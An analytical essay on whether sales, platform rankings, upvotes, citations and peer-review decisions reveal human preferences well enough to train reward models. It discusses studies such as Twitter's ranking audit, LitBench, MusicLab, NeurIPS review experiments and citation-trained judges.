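Suppose a writer who loves sea stories publishes a werewolf romance because she needs the money. The book is evidence that she expects readers to pay for werewolves. How accurate that expectation is depends on what she knows. If she has published twenty romances and seen the sales figures for each, she may be a better judge of romance readers than any paid rater, whereas a first-time novelist is mostly guessing. Sales also reflect only the preferences of people who can pay. If her income comes from advertising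 instead, she earns more by getting people to look at the page, whether or not they are glad they did.

A scientist who picks a topic to impress a hiring committee reveals what she thinks the committee respects. The committee is a very small audience, and its members may respect papers they wouldn't choose to read. An aunt who writes a bedtime story for her niece reveals what she thinks the niece likes. The best evidence of an author's own taste is probably something she wrote for no reward, under a false name, with no readers in mind, but such work is also the least likely to be promoted by a platform or saved by an archive.

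Most works come from a mixture of motives, which we can sometimes separate by seeing what happens when one changes. If a publisher starts paying twice as much for werewolf stories and a writer carries on with sea stories, she probably prefers sea stories, unless she has tried werewolf stories and can't write them. Oswald and colleagues changed a motive deliberately by paying members of two of their six communities $2 for each day on which they wrote a serious comment, up to $40. The comments in those communities came from a broader range of members. Someone who compared the records without knowing about the payments might conclude that more people in the paid communities cared about politics, which would be wrong because members had been assigned to communities at random.

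### What platforms remove and promote

After someone posts a work, the platform decides whether to keep it. These decisions can serve as found judgments, as in the collection by Spangher and colleagues. But a moderator may delete a story she enjoyed because it is in the wrong forum or its title lacks a required tag. Removals also understate the effect of the rules, since regular members know what the moderators will delete and don't post it. But a rule may do very little. Oswald and colleagues reminded two of their communities to stay civil and turned on Reddit's spam filter, and found no effect on how toxic the comments were or how evenly people took part, though there was little toxicity in any of the communities to begin with.

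Software then ranks what is left. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking software estimated how likely a user was to engage with each tweet in ten ways, such as replying, sharing it or spending at least two minutes on it. Tweets with a high combined score went to the top. Other users' reactions strongly affect this kind of ranking. According to *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, people saw tweets with no likes 88% less often than they would have in an unranked feed. But the auditors counted the likes weeks later, so some of those tweets may have had no likes because the ranking hid them.

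*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets the ranking had chosen for each user before the user saw them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed the user both sets in a random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

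The latest tweets were a useful comparison because users had chosen whom to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see anger in both sets, so the difference between the sets shows how much the ranking adds. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers about the latest tweets varied.

| What the researchers measured | Ranked tweets compared with the latest tweets |
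|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| User's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| User wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it, even though the ranking showed them political tweets they wanted less than the ones they would have seen otherwise. Similarly, the walker in Evans and colleagues' experiment set off for the vegetarian café and ended up in the donut shop. Someone who trained a model on clicks and replies would be training it on choices like that one. The survey answers aren't perfect evidence either, because some users may have said they wanted fewer angry tweets only because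 it sounds better.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted, out of the roughly twenty that user had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. A corpus selected by stated preferences would therefore have its own slant, at least in politics. The ranking picked about half of the rated tweets, so the feed might have looked different with more to choose from. The volunteers were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

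People who post learn what gets attention and may write more of it over time, an effect this audit could not measure. Oswald and colleagues found that members whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes wrote more the next day. They didn't assign the votes at random, so keen members may have written comments that were more popular, but it would be surprising if encouragement had no effect.

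This response is hard to remove from a corpus. Suppose 20% of the posts on a site are angry, and the ranking is twice as likely to show an angry post as a calm one. A third of the posts that readers see will then be angry. Writers notice, and a year later 40% of new posts are angry, which raises the share readers see to 57%. Someone with every post and a list of the ones the site showed could use the selection equation to work out that the ranking doubles an angry post's chance of being shown. But she would still mistake the 40% for what people wanted to write before the ranking influenced them, when half of it is their response to the ranking. An archive that saves every post, popular or not, has the same problem.

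### How dataset builders select again

Builders of training datasets choose from what platforms have kept. For GPT-2, its 2019 language model, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, if the links had at least three upvotes. Reddit's users at the time were mostly young men. OpenAI's dataset isn't available, but Gururangan and colleagues examined a public replica and found that 1% of its 311,000 websites supplied 75% of the documents. The biggest sources were British and American news organisations, such as the BBC and *The Washington Post*.

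Some dataset builders delete every document that contains a word on a blocklist. This removes a lot of pornography. Gururangan and colleagues note that it also removes a disproportionate amount of writing by and about minorities. For instance, it can delete a gay couple's wedding blog because of a word that also appears on pornographic sites.

OpenAI filtered web pages for its next model, GPT-3, with a classifier. Such a classifier is trained to distinguish examples of good text from a random sample of web pages by their words and short phrases. It then scores every page, and pages that resemble the good examples are more likely to be included in the training data. This repeats the deliberate mistake in Elkan and Noto's method, but their method also requires the good examples to be a random sample of all good text. OpenAI's examples were not a random sample, since they came from Wikipedia,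 books and pages popular on Reddit.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. It scored each article by the estimated probability that the text was high-quality. Scores were higher at larger schools and in richer, better-educated and more urban areas, but each of these effects was small. Scores were about one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, and also where the urban share of the population was 14 percentage points higher. Together, the features of schools and their areas explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

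Subject matter made a much larger difference. Pupils' opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

Some of the gap may exist because richer schools have better newspapers, but the filter also did badly on other tests of quality. It gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sites. Its scores for essays from an English-language exam correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks, and essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored nearly 70 points higher than essays about travelling in groups. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction.

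*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used a much broader sample of 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. It tested six quality filters and four programs that check whether a page is in English. One of the quality filters was trained on pages linked on Reddit. The tenth of pages it scored highest included 43% of those by game developers, and the tenth it scored lowest included 31% of those by home inspectors. In effect, the filter applied the tastes of Reddit's voters to millions of pages they had never seen.

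The researchers expected organisations, which can afford editors, to do better than individuals, but every filter favoured individuals. They found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores. One of the filters that check whether a page is in English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from northern Europe, partly because it misclassified foreign names as foreign text and partly because many of the pages also included a translation. Two quality filters were trained on Wikipedia by different methods, and their ratings of topics were only loosely correlated (0.38). It is hard to say whose idea of quality these filters represent if changing the method changes the ratings that much.

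The language-model projects that used these filters date from 2019 to 2023, and some builders have since changed their methods. In 2025, Tan and colleagues used web documents as reference answers and had a chat model rate the quality of each document. Such ratings may reflect the preferences of the people who trained the chat model, and may not favour the same writers as GPT-3's filter did. An outsider could repeat these audits on a newer filter if its developer described it in enough detail, but Lucy and colleagues complain that the makers of well-known commercial models often don't.

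### Junk and narrow authorship

Filtering out text that hardly anyone wants to read brings a corpus closer to people's preferences, no matter who does the filtering. Much of the raw web is text like this, such as stray computer code and repeated copies of the same privacy policy. The same argument supports removing machine-written spam, but not all machine-written text, since general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study thought some AI passages were better written than the human ones.

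This defence is weaker when a filter chooses between pages that people want. One filter removed only a tenth of all pages but nearly a third of the home inspectors' pages. Some of those were probably advertising, but someone with a damp cellar would rather read a home inspector's page than a game developer's. Even a sensible removal can misrepresent what people like. Lucy and colleagues read 20 pages from heavily filtered topics such as fashion, and found lists of product names that had probably accompanied pictures. The lists are of little use to a language model, but people who shop for clothes online liked something about those pages.

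A small group of authors can also serve a wide audience. Most people who use Wikipedia never edit it, but they can want the right date for a battle even if they have nothing in common with its editors. The busiest members of a health forum may answer the questions that hundreds of silent members came to ask. This works best when authors write for people unlike themselves and find out when they get something wrong.

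It works less well when what readers want depends on who they are. Wikipedia covers rural areas more thinly than cities, so a farmer who looks up her own district will probably find less than a Londoner who looks up his. In the communities Oswald and colleagues studied, silent members read what active members wrote but enjoyed it less than the active members did. A developer can't tell from a list of authors whether their work served its readers. She could ask a sample of readers, including some who never post, as Milli and colleagues did with tweets, but then she would be collecting explicit labels again.

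## Does popularity measure preference?

Readers also leave votes, downloads and citations, which a developer can collect without surveying anyone. But people can only vote for what they have seen. Suppose a site shows one story 10,000 times and it gets 200 upvotes, while another is shown 500 times and gets 50. The first story has four times as many votes, but it was upvoted 2% of the times it was shown, compared with 10% for the second.

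A vote count is a product of two things:

votes = views × share of viewers who vote

The mysteries and elegies posed the same problem, with submissions in place of views. The first story got 4 times as many votes as the second because it had 20 times as many views, even though its viewers voted for it at one-fifth the rate. A developer who treats the story with more votes as the winner will learn the opposite of what these viewers preferred.

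If the site publishes its view counts, she can get a better measure by dividing votes by views. But a rate of 20% means very little if it comes from one vote and five viewers. The two audiences may also differ, since the 500 may have searched for that kind of story while many of the 10,000 clicked by accident. Dividing by views also doesn't correct for people who vote for a story because others already have.

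### One set of songs, eight markets

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured how much people follow one another by running the same music market several times. The study's website let 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers, listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others each entered one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

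In one experiment the songs appeared in random order, and in the other each world listed its songs from most to least downloaded. The table's figures come from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, a later paper by two of the researchers, Salganik and Watts (2009). The last row gives the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs get the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song gets them all.

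| | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Visitors who played a song of average popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality of downloads in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Among people who saw no download counts, inequality in the sorted experiment was only 0.19. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. The songs that did best without any counts never did very badly in any world, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The differences between worlds were about 50% larger in the sorted experiment than in the unsorted one, though chance alone would produce an increase like that roughly 6% of the time. Sorting also changed the songs' positions as well as making their popularity more obvious, and people tend to click on whatever is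 at the top of a list even if they don't care what others chose.

The counts seem to have influenced what people played much more than what they thought of it. In the sorted experiment, 40% of plays in the eight worlds led to a download, compared with 38% among people who saw no counts. Songs with higher star ratings were also downloaded more often per play (correlation 0.87). So the share of listeners who downloaded a song was a good measure of how much people liked it, while the number of downloads depended heavily on how many people had played it.

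Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted experiment with 2,930 people who were older and came from a wider range of countries. Download counts again made success more unequal and less predictable. But the worlds differed less from one another than before, possibly because each person played about twice as many songs and so was less likely to miss good ones. Success also depended on the audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight teenage worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds with older participants.

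### A free first vote

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested how early votes affect a comment's later score. According to MIT News, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on a working news site similar to Reddit. Because chance decided which comments received a vote from the researchers, those comments were no better on average than the others, so any later difference in scores had to come from that vote.

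According to the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, a positive vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Negative votes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. The positive effect depended on the topic and on whether people were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies. The researchers attributed it partly to changed opinions and partly to more people voting.

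The experiment shows that the crowd corrected errors in only one direction. It doesn't show that scores are mostly luck, because a boost of 25% is small compared with the difference between a comment with three votes and one with 300. People also have to see a comment to correct its score. Few people will ever play a song at the bottom of a sorted list, and it has no unfair score for them to correct.

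This kind of luck may not harm a developer much, because averaging can reduce it. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds, the averages from the two experiments with teenagers correlated at 0.93. A developer can't rerun Reddit eight times, but she can average over many works. Suppose readers prefer a story with a twist to one without 70% of the time, but luck alone decides 40% of pairs. Stories with twists will then win 62% of pairs. The reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but with enough pairs a reward model will still learn that readers like twists.

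More data won't help if the luck favours one kind of story. In the experiment the first votes were random, but on a real site they may come from the author's friends. If people who write stories without twists have more friends, or the site promotes such stories, more data will increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer. A developer needs to worry most about whatever gives one kind of work more exposure than another.

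### Training on Reddit's votes

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, tried to remove some of these advantages before training reward models on votes. Their stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one person posts an idea and others reply with stories based on it. They built 43,827 training pairs from stories posted before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later ones. In each pair, the story with more upvotes is the winner, and the pairs have to satisfy four rules:

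- Both stories have at least ten upvotes, because very small counts are mostly noise.
- The gap is at least 25% of the winner's votes. A story with 14 votes can beat one with ten, but a story with 13 can't.
- The winner is the newer story, so it won despite having had less time to collect votes.
- Winners are shorter than losers as often as they are longer. At first 65% of the winners were longer, so the researchers removed pairs until the two cases balanced.

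Under the second rule, the winner needs at least a third more votes than the loser. That margin is slightly larger than the average boost from a free vote in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment. If Reddit works in a similar way, the rule would exclude many pairs that a single lucky vote could have decided.

The best reward model matched the votes on 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, was the best of the models with no special training, at 73%. Small open models scored 56% to 60%.

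To see how much the rules mattered, the researchers trained a smaller reward model on pairs selected with fewer rules. Without the timing and length rules, they had 395,000 pairs, and accuracy levelled off at 65%. With the timing rule but not the length rule, they had 1.03 million pairs, and accuracy levelled off at 70%, but the model nearly always scored the longer story higher. The best model reached 78% with far fewer than 1.03 million pairs, all selected using all four rules. The rules probably helped less than this gap suggests, because the best model had eight billion parameters and the smaller one had one billion. The test pairs also met all four rules, which favours a model trained on similar pairs.

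The timing rule corrects for only one cause of unequal exposure. A story posted six hours late may appear just as the prompt reaches Reddit's front page, and far more people will then see it than saw the early replies. A popular author may bring her own readers. Fein and colleagues had votes but no view counts, so they couldn't check for either.

The length rule has a different drawback. Readers may simply enjoy longer stories, in which case balancing the lengths removes a real preference, much as weighting the magazine's printed works back to its submissions removed the editor's taste. A developer can't tell from the votes whether she is doing this or correcting a bias, since longer stories might also win only because longer replies look more impressive. She might still choose to balance the lengths, because a language model trained on the unbalanced reward would soon learn to ramble.

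The researchers also read 50 pairs. Winning stories often had a surprising twist, a clever punchline or wordplay. In one, a tyrant queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. Many losing stories were dry or hard to follow, such as a science-fiction story with too many characters for its length. The losing stories didn't typically have bad grammar, so the votes apparently reflected more than basic competence.

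A reward model that predicts votes may not predict what readers prefer, so Fein and colleagues also ran a test with people. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked one best and one worst for each prompt. 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain compared the two, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They preferred the story ranked best 57% of the time and the one ranked worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices did no better than chance.

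This is evidence that votes on human stories can predict what other people think of new, machine-written ones, but the effect is small. These were the top and bottom stories out of 64, which a good judge should find easy to compare, yet under Bradley-Terry the result corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.33. Stories by the same two AI models may also be too similar for readers to have a strong preference. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people also upvote for social reasons, including altruism, and that the votes reflect the tastes of the groups overrepresented on Reddit.

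Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, used an even weaker signal for part of their training data. They took about 6,000 pairs of similar stories from Douban, a Chinese website, and treated the story with more readers in each pair as the winner. A reader count mostly measures exposure, because people have to open a story before they can find out whether they like it. It may still partly reflect liking if readers recommend good stories to friends. Their better reward model picked the preferred story out of four 75% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4o, the best existing model they tested. But the reader counts supplied only about 6% of the training pairs. In a much larger group, the loser was a human story that they had used an AI model to make worse, so the result is little evidence of how well a model can learn preferences from reader counts.

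### Citations as votes

A citation takes more effort than an upvote, and the person who gives it usually knows the subject. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of scientific papers, matching the two papers in each pair by narrow field and approximate date. One paper in each pair had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. Matching by field matters because a modest paper in a crowded field can collect more citations than an excellent one in a small field.

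They trained language models to read two titles and abstracts, reason about them, and say which paper had more citations. The training rewarded only correct answers. In the test, a model had to answer correctly twice, once with the papers in each order, so random guessing would score about 25%.

The best of the models trained on citations scored 82.7% on 1,000 pairs of papers, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6%. The difference is eleven pairs, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did better on computer science. It is more impressive that a fairly small model caught up with a leading one by learning from citations. The test also left out close calls, because one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other.

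The trained model did just as well on newer papers, scoring 83.1% on 904 pairs from 2025, after its training data ended. The improvement persisted when the researchers used only papers published after the base model's release, so it can't have come from information about those papers in the base model's training data. But recent papers have only had time to collect early citations, and some important work takes years to attract attention.

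One objection is that citations reflect the prestige of the journal or conference and the author's connections. If two papers are equally good, the one whose author has forty former students will probably get more citations. The judge's input never includes names, institutions or venues, but the abstract may still contain clues to them. For example, an abstract that describes an enormous experiment probably comes from a rich laboratory.

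Tong and colleagues tested this on 541 pairs of papers from the same field and quarter of the year, with both papers linked to the same computer scientist, and on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in both tests, so the judge can't have learned only to recognise famous authors or fashionable topics. The paired papers could still differ in their other authors and in where they appeared. The controls also apply only to the test, while the training labels include any advantage the winners got from prestige. A judge trained on those labels may favour work that merely sounds prestigious.

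Peer review provides better evidence against the objection. The judge was trained only on citations, yet it picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5% of 611 pairs of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers score a paper before most of its citations exist, so they can't be following the citation count. Reviewers and citing authors might still be swayed by the same fashions, however, and nobody can rerun the history of physics several times to find out how many of its famous papers owe their fame to an early lead.

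The researchers then used a judge of this kind to train a second model, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. For each paper, this model wrote several ideas, the judge compared them all in pairs, and training rewarded the ones that won most often. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then voted on whether the trained or the untrained model's idea had more potential impact, and the trained model's idea won 81.5% of the time.

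Most of that improvement didn't depend on citations. When an ordinary language model served as the judge during training, the win rate was already 73.0%, so learning from citations added 8.5 points. The trained model also won 54.2% of comparisons with ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but those three models were the voters. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no scientist took part in these evaluations and that nobody carried out any of the ideas. The results therefore show that other AI models tended to pick the trained model's ideas, but not that those ideas would earn citations.

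Even a perfect record of citations would describe a community rather than any one scientist. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven quantum algorithms researchers to choose between pairs of research proposals. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs. A reward model trained on both researchers' choices would have to treat those pairs as ties, although neither researcher was indifferent.

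On average, though, a model of the whole field's preferences predicted the seven people's choices about as well as versions adjusted to each person. The field model, which the researchers built with AI judges, scored 0.680 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adjusting it with 15 of each person's own choices raised the score to 0.693, a difference too small to mean much with ten test pairs per person. A popularity signal may be a reasonable first guess about a stranger's taste in research, as long as the stranger can correct it.

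### Taste without the obvious cues

LitBench's length problem raises the question of how well any reward model can predict taste once the easy clues are removed. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese ones, in genres from poetry to advertising. Twenty AI models wrote the texts. The researchers discarded any with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or failures to follow the instructions, and rejected pairs with large differences in length. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect, and at least two of the three who read each pair had to agree on the winner.

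Four standard reward models, which output a single number, averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Fourteen general-purpose language models averaged 53.9%. Reward models can score 95% on standard tests, where the worse answer is often false, unsafe or off topic. The researchers conclude that reward models have mostly learned to detect errors.

That seems broadly right, but the average is a rough figure. One of the four reward models was built to judge mathematics, so its low scores on poems are unsurprising. The published English scores for that model and a much larger one are identical in seven of the eight genres. This looks like a copying mistake, though leaving out one set would change the average by less than a point. Ying and colleagues also emphasize how much the scores vary between genres, citing a score of 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the scores in that genre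 are multiples of one eleventh, so it probably contains only eleven pairs, in which case 18.2% means the model got two right.

One reward model did far better, scoring 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. It writes out its reasoning before it chooses, and Ying and colleagues argue that judging taste may require this. Their other results give the idea little support, since two more reward models that reason first scored between 50% and 63%, and extra reasoning gave general-purpose models no consistent advantage. On Reddit stories, Fein and colleagues found that adding written reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. Still, the 81.8% score shows that the preferences in Ying and colleagues' test are predictable, so random choices by annotators can't explain the other models' low scores.

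None of the seven reward models in the test was trained on votes on stories, so the test doesn't show how LitBench's model would do. Ying and colleagues criticise LitBench for confusing preference with popularity and timing, which is a little unfair given LitBench's timing rule. Their own annotators had eight hours of training and a scoring guide that reserves the top mark for creative work fit to publish, so their choices reflect a particular standard of good writing. A Reddit reader who upvotes a story for a bad pun may be using a different standard, but her vote could still accurately record what she enjoyed.

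## What do gatekeepers select for?

A story may get no upvotes because nobody saw it, but an academic conference sends every paper it receives to several reviewers who know the field. Its records can therefore include rejected papers that somebody read. This makes acceptances look like good training data for a reward model, as long as they depend on the paper and not on who happened to review it.

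### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested whether different committees would accept the same papers. In 2014 its two programme chairs picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists.

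*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2021 conference, with 882 papers and without telling the reviewers. The two committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% if each had accepted the same share at random. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The 23.0% is much lower only because both committees rejected most papers. It also counts as agreement 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those, the figure is 26.6%.

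Some of this disagreement is harmless. When the organisers showed the senior reviewers the other committee's decisions and asked for their opinion, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In 45% the reviewers stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. But the committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. A corpus of highlighted papers may therefore be a less reliable record than a corpus of ordinary acceptances.

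To train a reward model, a developer would pair a paper that one committee accepted with one it rejected. In the 2021 experiment, a second committee accepted 49.4% of the papers the first had accepted and 14.9% of those it had rejected. If the second committee judged the papers in a pair independently, it would accept only the one the first committee accepted about 42% of the time, and only the other about 8% of the time. Otherwise, about half the time, it would accept both or reject both. When it accepted only one, it would agree with the first committee about 85% of the time. With enough pairs, a reward model can learn from labels this noisy, as it can from votes.

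Acceptance decisions may be getting noisier. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) examines another large machine-learning conference, where the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 for the 2023 conference to 40,458 for 2027. The paper fits a model to the reviewers' first ratings and simulates repeating each conference's review process with new reviewers. The second run accepted 56% of the papers accepted in the first for 2023, but only 47% for 2027, when random choice would give 32%. Most of the drop in the last year came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

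*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) found no clear trend at ICLR from 2017 to 2025, and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers. This is compatible with the results of Arbuzov and colleagues, because Huang used the scores reviewers gave after discussing the papers, and Arbuzov and colleagues found no trend in those scores either. Discussion brings scores closer together. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated this effect without giving the reviewers new information, the reviewers agreed more and the selection of accepted papers got worse. Real discussions can also correct mistakes, but a developer who has only the final scores will probably overestimate how much the reviewers agreed independently.

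### Do reviewers pick the papers that others cite?

Committees can also agree for bad reasons. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both just counted references. To see whether the 2014 reviewers had picked the right papers, they looked up each paper's citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones.

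The contrast is partly a statistical effect. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. If scores follow a bell curve, the conference accepts the top quarter, and scores predict citations equally well at every level, then a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.15 among accepted ones. The actual correlation among accepted papers is 0.05, but with a standard error of 0.05, this is only moderate evidence that reviewers are worse at judging strong papers.

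Later data also show a weak link. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, found correlations of 0.085 for papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021 and 0.148 for papers accepted at ICLR over six years. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared about 8,600 accepted ICLR papers with 13,700 rejected ones, so the narrow range of scores can't explain its result. It used the citation network to measure how disruptive each paper had been. Accepted and rejected papers were equally disruptive on average, and 10.3% of the rejected papers reached the top tenth for disruptiveness, against 9.5% of the accepted ones.

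This seems to conflict with Tong and colleagues' result that a model trained on citations usually picked the paper with the higher review score. But the papers in each of their pairs may have had very different review scores, whereas most accepted papers have similar scores.

Authors may be better than reviewers at predicting citations. ICML, a third machine-learning conference, asked authors in 2023 to rank their own submissions. According to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), these rankings predicted citations better than the review scores did. The two most-cited papers had middling review scores, but each was its author's top-ranked submission. However, authors may have increased citations to the papers they liked by giving more talks about them. Corpora also rarely include such rankings.

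### Learning from journal prestige

Thousands of verdicts together might show clearly what a field values, even if single verdicts are noisy. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested this in eight fields. For each field, experts sorted journals into four tiers of prestige. The researchers then trained language models to predict a journal's tier from a description of an article it had published.

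The description was a short pitch containing only the article's research question and theoretical framing, with no methods, results, author names or journal name. The test articles all appeared after June 2025, and each tier supplied a quarter of them, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In management, the researchers also gave the pitches to journal editors and editorial board members, junior researchers, and 11 leading AI models from March 2026, which their makers have since replaced.

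| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 general-purpose AI models, on average | 31.1% |
| 48 editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| The best general-purpose model | 38.8% |
| 174 junior researchers, by majority vote | 40.8% |
| The editors and board members, by majority vote | 41.6% |
| The best model trained on journal tiers | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties, so the editors' majority vote excludes 31 of the 120 pitches. The best trained model was small, with four billion parameters, and had learned from 4,479 pitches. Accuracy in the other fields ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

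So the publication record contains a pattern that a model can learn easily, but it is less clear that the pattern reflects good judgment. Gong and colleagues call the tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of objective merit. Every article in their data was published, so the label records where it ended up but not which journals rejected it. A researcher who needs a publication before her contract ends may send a strong paper straight to a modest journal that will answer quickly, in which case the label reflects her deadline. A developer would need the journals' rejection records to correct for this.

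The model may also have learned which topics each journal tends to publish. If one top journal published many papers on how founders choose their successors, while a journal in the lowest tier specialised in hotel staffing, a model could predict the tier from the topic without evaluating any idea. Gong and colleagues argue that superficial cues of this kind don't explain the results, because the same models scored close to chance before training. But an untrained model wouldn't have learned which topics go with which tier either, so the low scores before training don't rule out this explanation.

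In a more informative test, they applied models trained on management to the other seven fields. The best averaged 37.9% there, compared with 55.0% in management. Some of what it learned therefore applies elsewhere, but most is specific to management, and could be either the field's standards or the topics its journals favour.

The comparison is also weaker evidence against the editors than it seems, because they normally read a paper's methods and results and here saw neither. Each pitch received only about three votes. The editors agreed moderately on which pitches were better, but drew the lines between tiers in different places. The general-purpose models had similar trouble with the tiers. Six of the 11 never put any pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier.

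The gap was much smaller when the task was to pick the better of two pitches. GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before training on journal tiers and 84.3% afterwards, while GPT-5.2 scored 78.7% without such training. General-purpose models could therefore already rank pitches by tier fairly well. Much of the trained models' lead in the main test probably came from learning the boundaries between tiers, which a reward model doesn't need because it only has to rank pitches.

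As with votes, averaging many verdicts removes luck but not a bias that most reviewers share. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an experiment at WSDM, a 2017 conference on web search and data mining, in which only some reviewers could see the authors' names. Those reviewers favoured papers by famous authors and from prestigious institutions. In an older study, two psychologists resubmitted 12 published articles to the journals that had printed them, using invented, low-status affiliations. Nine went through review unrecognised, and the journals rejected eight of those. Luck could explain part of this result, because a very selective journal might also reject many of its own articles on a second reading. The WSDM experiment is stronger evidence, since both groups of reviewers judged the same papers.

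Standards also change. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on new articles, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The version trained on older articles put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which the researchers attribute to tougher competition for space in the best journals. An idea that would have got into a top journal in 2016 might not get in now, even if editors like it just as much.

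### Can gatekeepers say what they are looking for?

Gong and colleagues think that editors follow standards they can't fully put into words, and that a model can pick these up from examples. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's selections words can capture. They divided their collection of found judgments into 42 prediction tasks, such as which papers won a prize. For each task they built three kinds of predictor:

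- The first uses only programs that check something definite, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.
- The second adds criteria written in plain language, such as whether a story sounds right when read aloud. A language model scores each text on them.
- The third is a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgments, so it can also learn patterns that nobody has described.

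They measured how often each predictor ranks a text that people chose above one they didn't, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The share of the predictable preference that words can capture is then

articulable share = (score with written criteria − 0.5) ÷ (score of trained model − 0.5)

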